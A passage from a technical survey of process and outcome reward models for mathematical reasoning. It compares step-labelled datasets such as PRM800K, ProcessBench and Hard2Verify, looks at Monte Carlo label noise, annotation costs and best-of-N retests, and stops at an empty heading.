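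Unreliable ratings make low trace errors especially hard to interpret. Suppose raters catch 60% of faulty traces and wrongly flag 3% of sound ones. A system with a true trace error of 2% would then have a measured error of 4.1%, most of it false alarms. A system with a true error of 10% would measure 8.7%, so a fivefold difference would look like a twofold one. Noise that affects all systems equally therefore makes real differences look smaller. Noise can also create false differences if raters wrongly flag sound traces more often for one system.

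The raters agreed little at the study's lowest trace error, 3.4%. The lower end of its range is 0.0%, so the raters never considered the same trace in the sample faulty, and kappa for that system cannot be above zero.

The five randomly chosen "trace errors" in the paper illustrate the problem. One is the fish-counting solution with the blank step, which the researchers considered correct. In another, Carl buys 60 cookies at $0.10 each and pays with a $10 bill. The flagged step enters the price into the calculator with a stray digit many decimal places down, then rounds the total to the correct $6. The solution then gives the correct change, $4. A strict rater can call that step wrong, but few readers would call the reasoning faulty. Five examples are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

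### PRM800K

OpenAI's dataset is much larger. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and published them all as PRM800K. They trained on about 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions, excluding labels collected for quality control and those on steps where the labeller could not complete the task. The roughly 26% of labels they excluded is therefore not an error rate or comparable with the 21% that DeepMind discarded.

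Labellers rated alternative steps in the first phase, which was slow, and the researchers abandoned it after collecting only about 40,000 labels. Each solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in neutral steps or needed constant correction.

Before the second phase, every labeller had to answer 30 screening questions. The researchers had marked which steps in each solution a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, and they admitted people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This test is harder to pass by luck than DeepMind's, but someone who is right 70% of the time would still have about a 28% chance of passing. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling. They removed labellers whose work had become too poor and used common mistakes to prepare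 training material.

Lightman and colleagues do not report how often two labellers agreed on the same solution. The 75% bar is a minimum for admission, so it does not show how accurate the labels were on average. Most of the chosen solutions ended in wrong answers, which probably made the labels more consistent, because DeepMind's labellers were most consistent on such solutions. But OpenAI's problems were harder, and it chose solutions that a reward model had wrongly rated highly.

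*VersaPRM* (2025) describes a dataset of solutions labelled by a language model and estimates, from a manual check of some of the labels, that about 75% of the solutions were labelled correctly. It calls this comparable to manually labelled datasets such as PRM800K, which would mean that about a quarter of PRM800K's solutions are wrongly labelled. This is weak evidence because the comparison serves mainly to support the quality of the paper's own dataset.

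### ProcessBench

PRM800K is a poor test of whether a model can find errors, because its second-phase solutions stop at the first wrong step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found only 90 suitable complete solutions in PRM800K's test data and built a larger benchmark, *ProcessBench*, with 3,400 solutions.

The problems come from the GSM8K and MATH test sets and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open language models wrote the solutions, some in many fragments and others in a few long paragraphs, so another language model redivided every solution into steps of similar scope. The researchers then chose equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers.

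The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial, but they were still slower and less accurate when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore showed them the reference solutions and answers, accepting a risk of bias that OpenAI had avoided, and told them to check every step of the model's solution anyway.

Three experts judged each solution independently. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same verdict. They discarded solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, as well as the few (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but in which the experts found no error. In all, they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

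The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three experts agreed:

| Source of the problem | Faulty solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder. It is also lower for faulty solutions, partly because the experts must agree on the exact step, not just on whether the solution is sound. Across the benchmark, the first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of the solutions the researchers kept, and on roughly 46% when the discarded solutions are included. These figures suggest that step labels are much less certain on competition problems than on grade-school problems, although they are not directly comparable with DeepMind's 92% for grade-school problems, which measures agreement between pairs of labellers.

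Repeated voting makes the final labels more reliable than one person's labels. It also removes the solutions the experts disagreed about most, so the benchmark measures performance on solutions they could agree on. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that removing solutions this way could bias the selection of problems, and that some labels may still be wrong, especially at olympiad level.

The benchmark's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

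F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names the correct first error and *b* is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything has *a* = 0 and scores 0, although it is right about every sound solution. A model with *a* = 40% and *b* = 90% scores 55, below the ordinary average of 65. This differs from the usual F1 score in machine learning, which combines precision and recall. The overall score is the plain average over the four sources, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from each of the others. Researchers were still using the benchmark and this formula in September 2026, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

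### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended expert labelling to recent olympiad problems. The benchmark contains 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, written by leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). About 78.5% of the problems are open-ended, mostly proofs, so a verifier cannot simply compare the final answer with one it remembers.

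Under the guidelines, a step counts as correct only if it is both true and justified, and any step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as incorrect. Annotators also had to check that the conditions of every theorem the model cited were met. According to the guidelines, when a proof leaves out a whole case, there is no obvious place to mark the error because the missing argument is not a step.

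Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They saw official solutions, with a warning that other approaches could be valid, and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. One person annotated each solution, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. Pandit and colleagues report how long this took but give no agreement statistic such as kappa, so the reliability of these labels is harder to judge than that of the ProcessBench labels.

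Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, with the longest taking four hours. The whole project took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

### What the labels cost

Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI disclosed how many hours its labelling took or what it cost. Their papers don't give wages either, though Uesato and colleagues mention a policy of paying at least the living wage where a participant lives.

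The best-known estimate of the time spent labeling PRM800K is in a footnote by Davidson and colleagues, who assume that each of the 800,000 labels took at least five seconds. They put the total at thousands of hours, but their figures give about 1,100. The same assumption gives about 1,500 hours for all 1,085,590 labels.

Five seconds is probably too short. The solutions averaged about 11 labelled steps, so a labeller would have had to check a competition solution in under a minute. The total depends almost entirely on this assumption:

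| Time per label | Hours for 800,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds (Davidson and colleagues' assumption) | 1,100 |
| 30 seconds (for illustration) | 6,700 |
| 16 minutes (the pace of Hard2Verify) | about 215,000 |

The last row indicates how expensive a dataset the size of PRM800K would be for olympiad proofs. It is not a realistic estimate for PRM800K itself, whose steps were shorter and whose labellers did not review each solution three more times. Choosing which solutions to label, as OpenAI did with active learning, can reduce the number needed but not the time each one takes.

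Measuring trace error can take more labelling than training a PRM. DeepMind's training set required about 2,400 ratings, including duplicates and ratings it later discarded. Its evaluation required about 4,000, because two people rated 200 solutions from each of ten systems. At Hard2Verify's pace, labelling 2,000 solutions would take about 5,000 hours. The time this takes helps explain why researchers so often grade only final answers, even when they are interested in reasoning.

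### How far language models have replaced labellers

By 2026 much of the labeling of training data had moved from people to machines. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how researchers had cut annotation costs by asking a language model to judge the steps or by computing Monte Carlo step labels from final answers. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* adds that the incentive to automate is stronger in law and medicine, where experts cost more than in mathematics.

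A language model labelled all 84,098 solutions in the VersaPRM dataset, which is slightly larger than OpenAI's training set. The model was instructed to rate each step as good, OK or bad, in imitation of OpenAI's three categories. It was also given the correct answer, so it may share the human labellers' tendency to judge solutions with correct answers less critically.

On ProcessBench, the best model of 2024 was about as accurate as one expert. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, and individual experts score about 88.5 when their verdicts are compared with the final labels using the same formula. The 88.5 overstates the experts' accuracy, because their own verdicts helped decide the labels and because it leaves out the solutions on which they could not agree. Most other models scored far lower, including GPT-4o at 61.9 and the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, at 71.5.

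Hard2Verify shows a larger gap on recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, the strongest verifier tested, accepted 94% of the steps that people had judged correct but caught only 79% of those they had judged wrong. Weaker models accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B caught 10% of the wrong steps and scored 2.5 at finding the first error, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a general claim for only one input. The annotators noticed, but an open model used as a verifier accepted the step. A PRM trained on that model's labels would learn to overlook the same kind of error.

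People increasingly audit small samples instead of labelling whole datasets. A recent example from outside mathematics is *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for information and used the language model QwQ-32B to label steps. The researchers judged 50 of its solutions themselves and agreed with 84% of its step labels. They also had a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.7, review 500 samples. It agreed most on search quality and answer correctness, but reasoning steps made up only 10% of that audit.

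*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar check on Monte Carlo labels for a system that writes software tests. People reviewed 450 labels and corrected 46, about 10%. Because they were reviewing existing labels rather than labeling from scratch, they may have left some mistakes uncorrected.

Raw agreement percentages are as hard to interpret here as in DeepMind's evaluation. If a person and a model each approve 80% of steps, they will agree on 68% of steps by chance, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

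## Step labels computed from final answers

Because human step labels are expensive, researchers began computing step labels from final answers in late 2023. PRMs trained on these labels usually select slightly more correct answers than ORMs. But the labels estimate how likely a solution is to succeed rather than whether a step is right, and they often conflict with human judgements.

### How the labels work

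To compute a Monte Carlo step label, a model called the completer continues the solution from the step *N* times, and a program checks the *N* final answers. If *K* of them are correct, there are two ways to turn the count into a label:

- soft label = *K* / *N*
- hard label = 1 if *K* ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the completer finishes the pencil problem eight times from the correct step 24 − 12 = 12, and three of the eight attempts reach the right answer, 15. The soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

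Both labels depend on *q*, the probability that the completer reaches the correct answer from that step. The soft label equals *q* on average, but it varies a lot with only eight attempts. If *q* is 0.375, the label's standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8), or 0.17, so another eight attempts could easily produce two or five successes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained PRMs to predict a range for *q* consistent with the number of successes, instead of matching the observed success rate exactly. This raised average best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on mathematics benchmarks, most of which include images. Some of the gain may come from the paper's selection rule, which also penalised uncertain steps.

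The hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so it depends on the number of attempts as well as on the step:

| Chance of success per attempt (*q*) | Hard label is 1, 8 attempts | Hard label is 1, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% |
| 37.5% | 98% | over 99% |

Almost any step from which success is possible gets a hard label of 1 if enough attempts are made. Consistent with this, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive hard labels are least reliable when only a few attempts succeeded.

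### How the labels go wrong

A wrong step can get a positive label if the completer corrects the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it. In the false positive for the pencil problem, the second step counts the returned pencils as sold and gets 12 + 3 = 15. Most completions would then subtract 15 from 24 and answer 9. If one of the eight instead gives 15 as the number left, which is the correct answer, the hard label for the faulty step is 1.

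A correct step gets a label of 0 if the completer never reaches the correct final answer from it. For example, after the correct step 24 − 12 = 12, a weak completer might leave out the returned pencils in all eight attempts and answer 12.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* shows both errors carrying over into a PRM trained on hard labels. The PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. It gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly gives the value of the base-3 number 212 as 23.

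### Two uses of the same answers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the name PRM both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether a solution will succeed. OpenAI's PRM judges whether steps are correct, while a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts success.

An ORM that makes a prediction after every step is also of the second kind, as Havrilla and colleagues' formula for its score implies. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, give a short proof. Suppose *n* training solutions begin with the same steps, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if solution *i* ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model gives this shared beginning a single score *v*, and training minimises the squared error

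Σ (*v* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)².

The best score is the average of the *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is the share of these solutions that succeed. With enough data, the model therefore learns the probability of success from each point, which is also what a soft Monte Carlo label estimates. (Some later work rewards the change in this probability from one step to the next.)

An ORM and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels differ mainly in how much data is behind each label. Long solutions rarely share many steps, so an ORM is typically trained on one outcome for each partial solution and has to generalise from similar ones. A Monte Carlo label averages several outcomes for the same partial solution. Both kinds of label come only from final answers, so when a PRM of this kind beats an ORM, the experiment has compared two uses of outcome data.

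Monte Carlo labels also provide only one of the two benefits that OpenAI found in step labels. They roughly locate the first error, but they don't reliably exclude false positives. The last step of a false positive automatically gets a label of 1 because the final answer is correct.

The methods being compared also use unequal amounts of computation. Labeling one 10-step solution with eight completions per step requires generating 80 completions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimated that collecting labels this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

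They also showed that final answers can produce step scores without any completions. They trained a language model on whole solutions labelled by final answer, and defined the score of a solution *y* as

*r*(*y*) = β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)],

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the trained model assigns to the solution, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. The logarithm turns the score into a sum over tokens, so each step has its own share of the total. On MATH-500, this model selected solutions better than the team's own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, the best-known Monte Carlo method. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to its training brought no further gain.

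### Math-Shepherd

Wang, Li and colleagues introduced Math-Shepherd in December 2023. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea they took from tree search in game-playing programs. They had models with 7 and 13 billion parameters write 15 solutions each to every training problem. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. A 7-billion-parameter completer then finished each solution eight times from every step. They trained their PRMs on hard labels and scored each solution by its lowest step score.

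The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each method chose among 256 solutions:

| Policy | Dataset | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 83.9 | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
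| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 35.1 | 36.4 | 37.3 |

The PRM came first in all eight rows, which is better evidence than any single row. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test an ORM trained with as much computation as the PRM's labels required, so the table doesn't show which method makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

They also used the reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The ORM gave one reward at the end of a solution, and the PRM gave one after each step. Each trained policy then wrote one solution per test problem, always choosing the most likely next token. The table gives the percentage solved:

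| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the policy's own correct solutions | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with the ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with the PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

The PRM outperformed the ORM by 2.3 to 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 to 1.7 points on MATH. The experiment had no PPO run with a plain final-answer reward, although the training problems have known answers, so it doesn't show whether either learned reward model was better than checking the answer.

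The PRM was less useful for selecting solutions after it had been used to train the policy. On MATH-500, selecting among the improved Mistral policy's solutions gave an accuracy of 41.1% with the PRM, 41.3% with the ORM and 42.3% with majority voting. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original reward models were too weak to judge the stronger policy.

To check the labels, the researchers judged 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched these judgements 86% of the time with four completions per step, but became less accurate with more completions, as expected from the way hard labels are calculated. Soft labels moved closer to the human judgements with more completions, but PRMs trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well. The 86% may not apply to the PRMs' training data, which the researchers labelled using a much smaller completer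 and eight completions per step. Completers trained without the test questions also produced clearly worse labels.

### Outcome-supervised value models

A month before Math-Shepherd, Yu and colleagues tested whether labels for correctness or for success better guide a solution while the policy is still writing it. In their guided search, the policy writes several versions of the next step, then continues from the partial solutions that a scoring model rates highest. They argued that the scoring model should predict success, because a step can be correct without leading to the correct final answer.

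This is common in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 6, 6, 6 and 6, the player can add all four. The step 6 ÷ 6 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 6 and 6, which cannot be combined to make 24.

Yu and colleagues trained three kinds of scoring model on the same solutions, all starting from Llama2-7B. The first was trained on final answers, the second on labels marking correct steps, and the third on labels marking steps that were correct and helpful. The step labels came from GPT-4 for GSM8K and from a rule-based program for the Game of 24. In a check on 116 solutions, GPT-4's labels matched those of three human annotators 86% to 87% of the time, and the annotators' labels matched each other's 88% to 91% of the time.

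The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using the best setting for how many partial solutions the guided search keeps:

| Task | Method | Samples | Final-answer labels | Correct steps | Correct and helpful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Choose a finished solution | 20 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | Choose a finished solution | 100 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K | Guided search | 20 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 71.3 |
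| GSM8K | Guided search | 100 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 74.9 |
| Game of 24 | Choose a finished solution | 20 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| Game of 24 | Choose a finished solution | 100 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Game of 24 | Guided search | 20 | 78.7 | 53.3 | 78.7 |
| Game of 24 | Guided search | 100 | 98.3 | 88.7 | 96.7 |

On GSM8K, labels for correct steps did about as well as final-answer labels. In the Game of 24, guided search with labels for correct steps did worse than choosing among finished solutions. When the search generated 100 samples but kept only one partial solution at a time, it solved 4.7% of the problems with the model trained on correct steps and 84.3% with the model trained on final answers.

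Yu and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing the two sets of step labels, which matched for 98.6% of GSM8K steps but only 56.9% of Game of 24 steps. They conclude that correct steps in GSM8K typically lead to correct answers. The 98.6% match supports only a weaker claim, that GPT-4 rarely called a correct step unnecessary. The policy still got about two-thirds of its unguided GSM8K solutions wrong.

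The model trained on final answers also did best at choosing among finished Game of 24 solutions. Part of this advantage was undesirable, because some solutions reached 24 through incorrect steps. The model could choose these and still receive credit, while the models trained on steps rejected them.

Yu and colleagues judged outcome supervision more efficient overall. Training their GSM8K models took 7,473 known answers for outcome supervision and about 2.6 million step judgements for process supervision. They acknowledged that outcome supervision may need a much larger set of solutions to work well. On GSM8K, guided search worked best with the labels for correct and helpful steps.

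### A test with larger reward models

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), the PRM beat the ORM on MATH-500 in best-of-64 selection at every reward-model size tested. The researchers built the reward models from GLM language models and computed Monte Carlo labels only for mathematics problems. For programming and general chat, they trained the PRM on whole-response labels, as they did the ORM.

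The PRM had no consistent advantage outside mathematics. With 9 billion parameters, it beat the ORM on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but lost on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 32 billion parameters, it lost on LiveCodeBench but won on GPQA. Hou and colleagues show these comparisons only in charts without error bars, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the differences are.

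They used the PRM's prediction at the last step as its score for a solution. At that step, a Monte Carlo label records whether the final answer is correct, as an ORM's label does. Any benefit over an ORM must therefore come from training on the earlier steps, which may teach the model to read a solution more carefully. Because the PRM did not generalise well to other tasks, the researchers used only ORMs for reinforcement learning.

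### How noisy the labels are

Math-Shepherd compared its Monte Carlo labels with human judgements on 160 GSM8K steps. Later studies made the same comparison on harder problems and found much more noise. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the expert-labelled solutions in ProcessBench. It ran eight completions from each step and predicted the error to be at the first step from which no completion reached the correct final answer. The share of noisy labels was 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

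These appear to be percentages of solutions rather than steps. One wrong step label can misplace the first error in a solution, so a moderate error rate per step is enough to mislabel many solutions. If each label in a 10-step solution had an independent 93% chance of being right, all 10 would be right only 48% of the time.

The noise in the labels depended on how well the completer could solve the problem. On problems it usually failed, the completer tended to place the error too early, because it couldn't complete the solution even from correct steps. On problems it usually solved, a strong completer often placed the error too late, because it corrected mistakes in the steps it was given. A better completer therefore places fewer errors too early but can place more of them too late.

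Ding and colleagues reduced the noise to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. They did this partly by selecting problems that the completer usually solved, so the cleaner labels cover fewer hard problems. They also adjusted some soft labels for the completer's ability, using

adjusted label = min(soft label / *s*, 1),

where *s* is the completer's success rate when it solves the whole problem from the start. In the pencil example, if the completer normally succeeds 40% of the time, a soft label of 0.375 becomes 0.94. The original label looked low because the completer was weak, and the step had barely reduced its chance of success.

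Noisy labels harmed error detection much more than selection. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9, compared with 56.5 for one trained on OpenAI's human labels. On the Omni-MATH part, the Math-Shepherd PRM accepted 95.0% of sound solutions but located the first error in only 4.0% of faulty ones. Yet in best-of-8 selection across four benchmarks, it averaged 68.3%, close to the 69.3% of the PRM trained on human labels. A PRM trained on SCAN's labels reached 59.1 on ProcessBench and 70.1% in selection. The Qwen team compared label sources more fully in 2025.

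Models can also learn to detect errors from final answers, without Monte Carlo labels. *FreePRM* (2025) reports a ProcessBench score of 53.0 for a model trained on step labels guessed from whether each solution's final answer was correct.

The January 2026 study of noise-aware learning compared hard labels for individual steps with human labels from the PRM800K test data, using seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The labels matched 61.0% to 66.5% of the time, and larger completers were no better. The study then used a language model to look for successful completions that had explicitly corrected the step in question, and counted these as failures. Agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

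This correction raised a PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. The researchers then retrained the PRM several times, replacing a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two differed strongly, and the ProcessBench score reached 57.4. These gains depend on more than final answers, because the language model that looked for corrections had to judge the reasoning.

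## Retests of reward models as selectors of solutions, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's PRM led its ORM by 5.8 percentage points on MATH-500. When other laboratories compared the two kinds of reward model using stronger policies, the PRM's lead in correct answers was usually much smaller, and sometimes the ORM did better. Models trained on step labels were still clearly better at finding the first mistake in a solution, which best-of-N measures poorly.

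### The Qwen team's comparison of label sources

In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published the most detailed retest, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The team first tested PRMs trained on Monte Carlo step labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised for mathematics, generated eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench. The PRMs selected a solution with the correct answer 64.4% to 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% for majority voting.

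A PRM trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human step labels, also fell short of majority voting, at 64.9%. The team then compared sources of labels more systematically, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model each time. The table gives average accuracy in best-of-8 selection and the score on ProcessBench, the expert-labelled test of finding the first wrong step:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
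|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On the Qwen team's data, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels were the best at selecting solutions but worse at finding errors than those trained on human or language-model labels. The differences in selection are small and depend on the scoring rule. The results in the table come from multiplying the step scores. Using the lowest step score instead raises the PRM trained on human labels to 65.6%, which is still below majority voting.

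The differences on ProcessBench are much larger. The human labels helped most on harder problems, although OpenAI's labellers had judged only solutions to MATH problems. On the benchmark's Omni-MATH problems, the PRM trained on human labels scored 44.3, compared with 36.1 for the language model's labels and 19.8 for the team's Monte Carlo labels. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo labels did best, scoring 74.0 compared with 68.2 for the human labels.

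Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by keeping only solutions for which the Monte Carlo method and the language model put the first error in the same place. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the language model's labels. In a larger experiment, the filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Hard labels then clearly outperformed soft ones, although they had done about equally well before filtering. The researchers think noise had hidden the difference.

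### What best-of-N rewards

The team traced the mismatch between selection and error-finding to three biases in best-of-N. One is that best-of-N counts a false positive, a solution with the correct answer but faulty steps, as a success. In the pencil problem, if the only other candidates give the wrong answer 12, a PRM that rejects the false positive scores worse than one that accepts it. The team checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found that a larger share had faulty steps on harder problems.

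Best-of-N results therefore overstate how well a tolerant PRM judges steps. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct answer and at least one wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in about 4% of them, and the one trained on human labels did so in about a third. The team's final PRM, with 72 billion parameters, located it in about two-thirds. All the PRMs from other developers averaged below 30% across the four parts of the benchmark.

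The remaining bias concerns which step a PRM scores lowest. Whether one multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum, a single low score can rule out a solution. Four of the PRMs tested gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N makes them behave like ORMs.

The position of the lowest score is only indirect evidence, since a solution's first mistake may be in its last step. But the conclusion is plausible for these models, because three of the four derived their step scores from final answers, and a model's predictions of success can be most confident once the solution includes the answer.

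For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, the researchers recommend using only the last step's score, because it reflects the whole solution. Their detailed results only partly support this. When selecting among the 7B policy's solutions, the last step's score worked best for only one of four PRMs trained by Math-Shepherd's method.

### The Qwen team's PRM and ORM compared

The team trained the final PRM on the filtered labels and compared it with an ORM of the same size from its earlier work, so the two models differed in both training data and type of label. In the table, the upper bound is the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution had the correct answer.

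| Policy and test | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B policy, best-of-8, seven benchmarks | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| 72B policy, best-of-8, seven benchmarks | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 77.5 |
| 7B policy, best-of-64, six benchmarks | 56.3 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 76.3 |

The two reward models are nearly equal in the first two rows. The ORM's lead in the third row comes from AIME 2024, an American competition exam with 30 problems, where the ORM selected correct solutions to 11 and the PRM to 7. Without that exam, the PRM would lead 66.3% to 65.3%.

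On MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks in the third row, the PRM selected a correct solution for 87.8% of problems and the ORM for 82.0%. OpenAI found the same 5.8-point gap in 2023. Majority voting did better than the ORM, at 84.2%. With eight solutions per problem, the two reward models had scored almost the same on MATH, at 88.7% and 88.5%. This fits OpenAI's finding that a PRM's lead grows as the reward models rank more solutions.

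The near-tie at best-of-8 is weak evidence against OpenAI's 2023 result, which came from ranking 1,860 solutions per problem. With eight solutions per problem, majority voting already scored 87.1% on MATH and the upper bound was 92.0%, so even a perfect reward model could have gained only 4.9 points. OpenAI's PRM had beaten majority voting by 8.6 points.

With 64 solutions, the upper bound was 20 points above majority voting, but neither reward model gained more than 4.2 points on average, so lack of room for improvement does not fully explain the small gains. The size of the reward model relative to the policy also mattered. The team's 7-billion-parameter PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 points when selecting among the 7B policy's solutions, but with the 72B policy it scored 69.9%, compared with 70.2% for majority voting.

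Using the PRM to select steps during generation did not produce a larger lead over the ORM. With a less specialised policy, the researchers generated eight versions of each step and kept the one the PRM scored highest. This solved 66.6% of problems, compared with 66.5% when the ORM chose among eight finished solutions.

The two models differed far more clearly in finding errors, with the PRM scoring 78.3 on ProcessBench and the ORM 38.9. Even so, the ORM outscored several PRMs from other developers, including Math-Shepherd's, which scored 31.5, so it had learned something about steps from labels on whole solutions.

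### A comparison on the same human labels

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (October 2025, later revised), Dong Bok Lee, Seanie Lee and colleagues removed the difference in training data between process and outcome reward models. For mathematics, they trained both kinds on PRM800K, starting from the same base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each reward model then chose among 16 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH.

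The researchers built each kind of reward model in two versions. A discriminative model outputs a score directly, like those of DeepMind and OpenAI. A generative model first writes out a check of the solution and then gives a verdict, which the researchers averaged over 16 checks.

The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as in OpenAI's study, and the smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. Both generative models did better than the discriminative ones, but the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. Lee and colleagues present the mathematics results in charts without printed values, so the sizes of these leads are uncertain.

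To train their ORM, the researchers labelled a solution correct only if OpenAI's labellers had approved every step. They did not use automatic checks of final answers. The comparison therefore resembles the part of OpenAI's small-scale experiment that isolated the benefit of knowing where an error is.

PRM800K may also put an ORM at a disadvantage, because most of the dataset's solutions are wrong, so labels on whole solutions carry little information. The researchers balanced the numbers of positive and negative verdicts for the generative models, which may have helped the generative ORM.

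### Noise in the step labels

Lee and colleagues also tested how much labeling errors harm PRMs. They flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K from right to wrong or from wrong to right, varying both the share of solutions affected and the probability of flipping each label within those solutions. They then trained PRMs on the altered labels and used them to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems had the correct answer.

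The discriminative PRM deteriorated sharply as the noise increased, while the generative PRM was much less affected. One likely reason is that PRM training normally ignores every step after the first one labelled wrong. If a flipped label marks the second of eight sound steps as wrong, the model trains on that incorrect label and learns nothing from the six steps after it.

Random flips are a simplification, because the errors in Monte Carlo labels follow patterns that a model can learn. The simulation shows that a PRM's quality depends heavily on its labels, but not how much a particular automatic labeling method harms it.

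### Long solutions and self-correction

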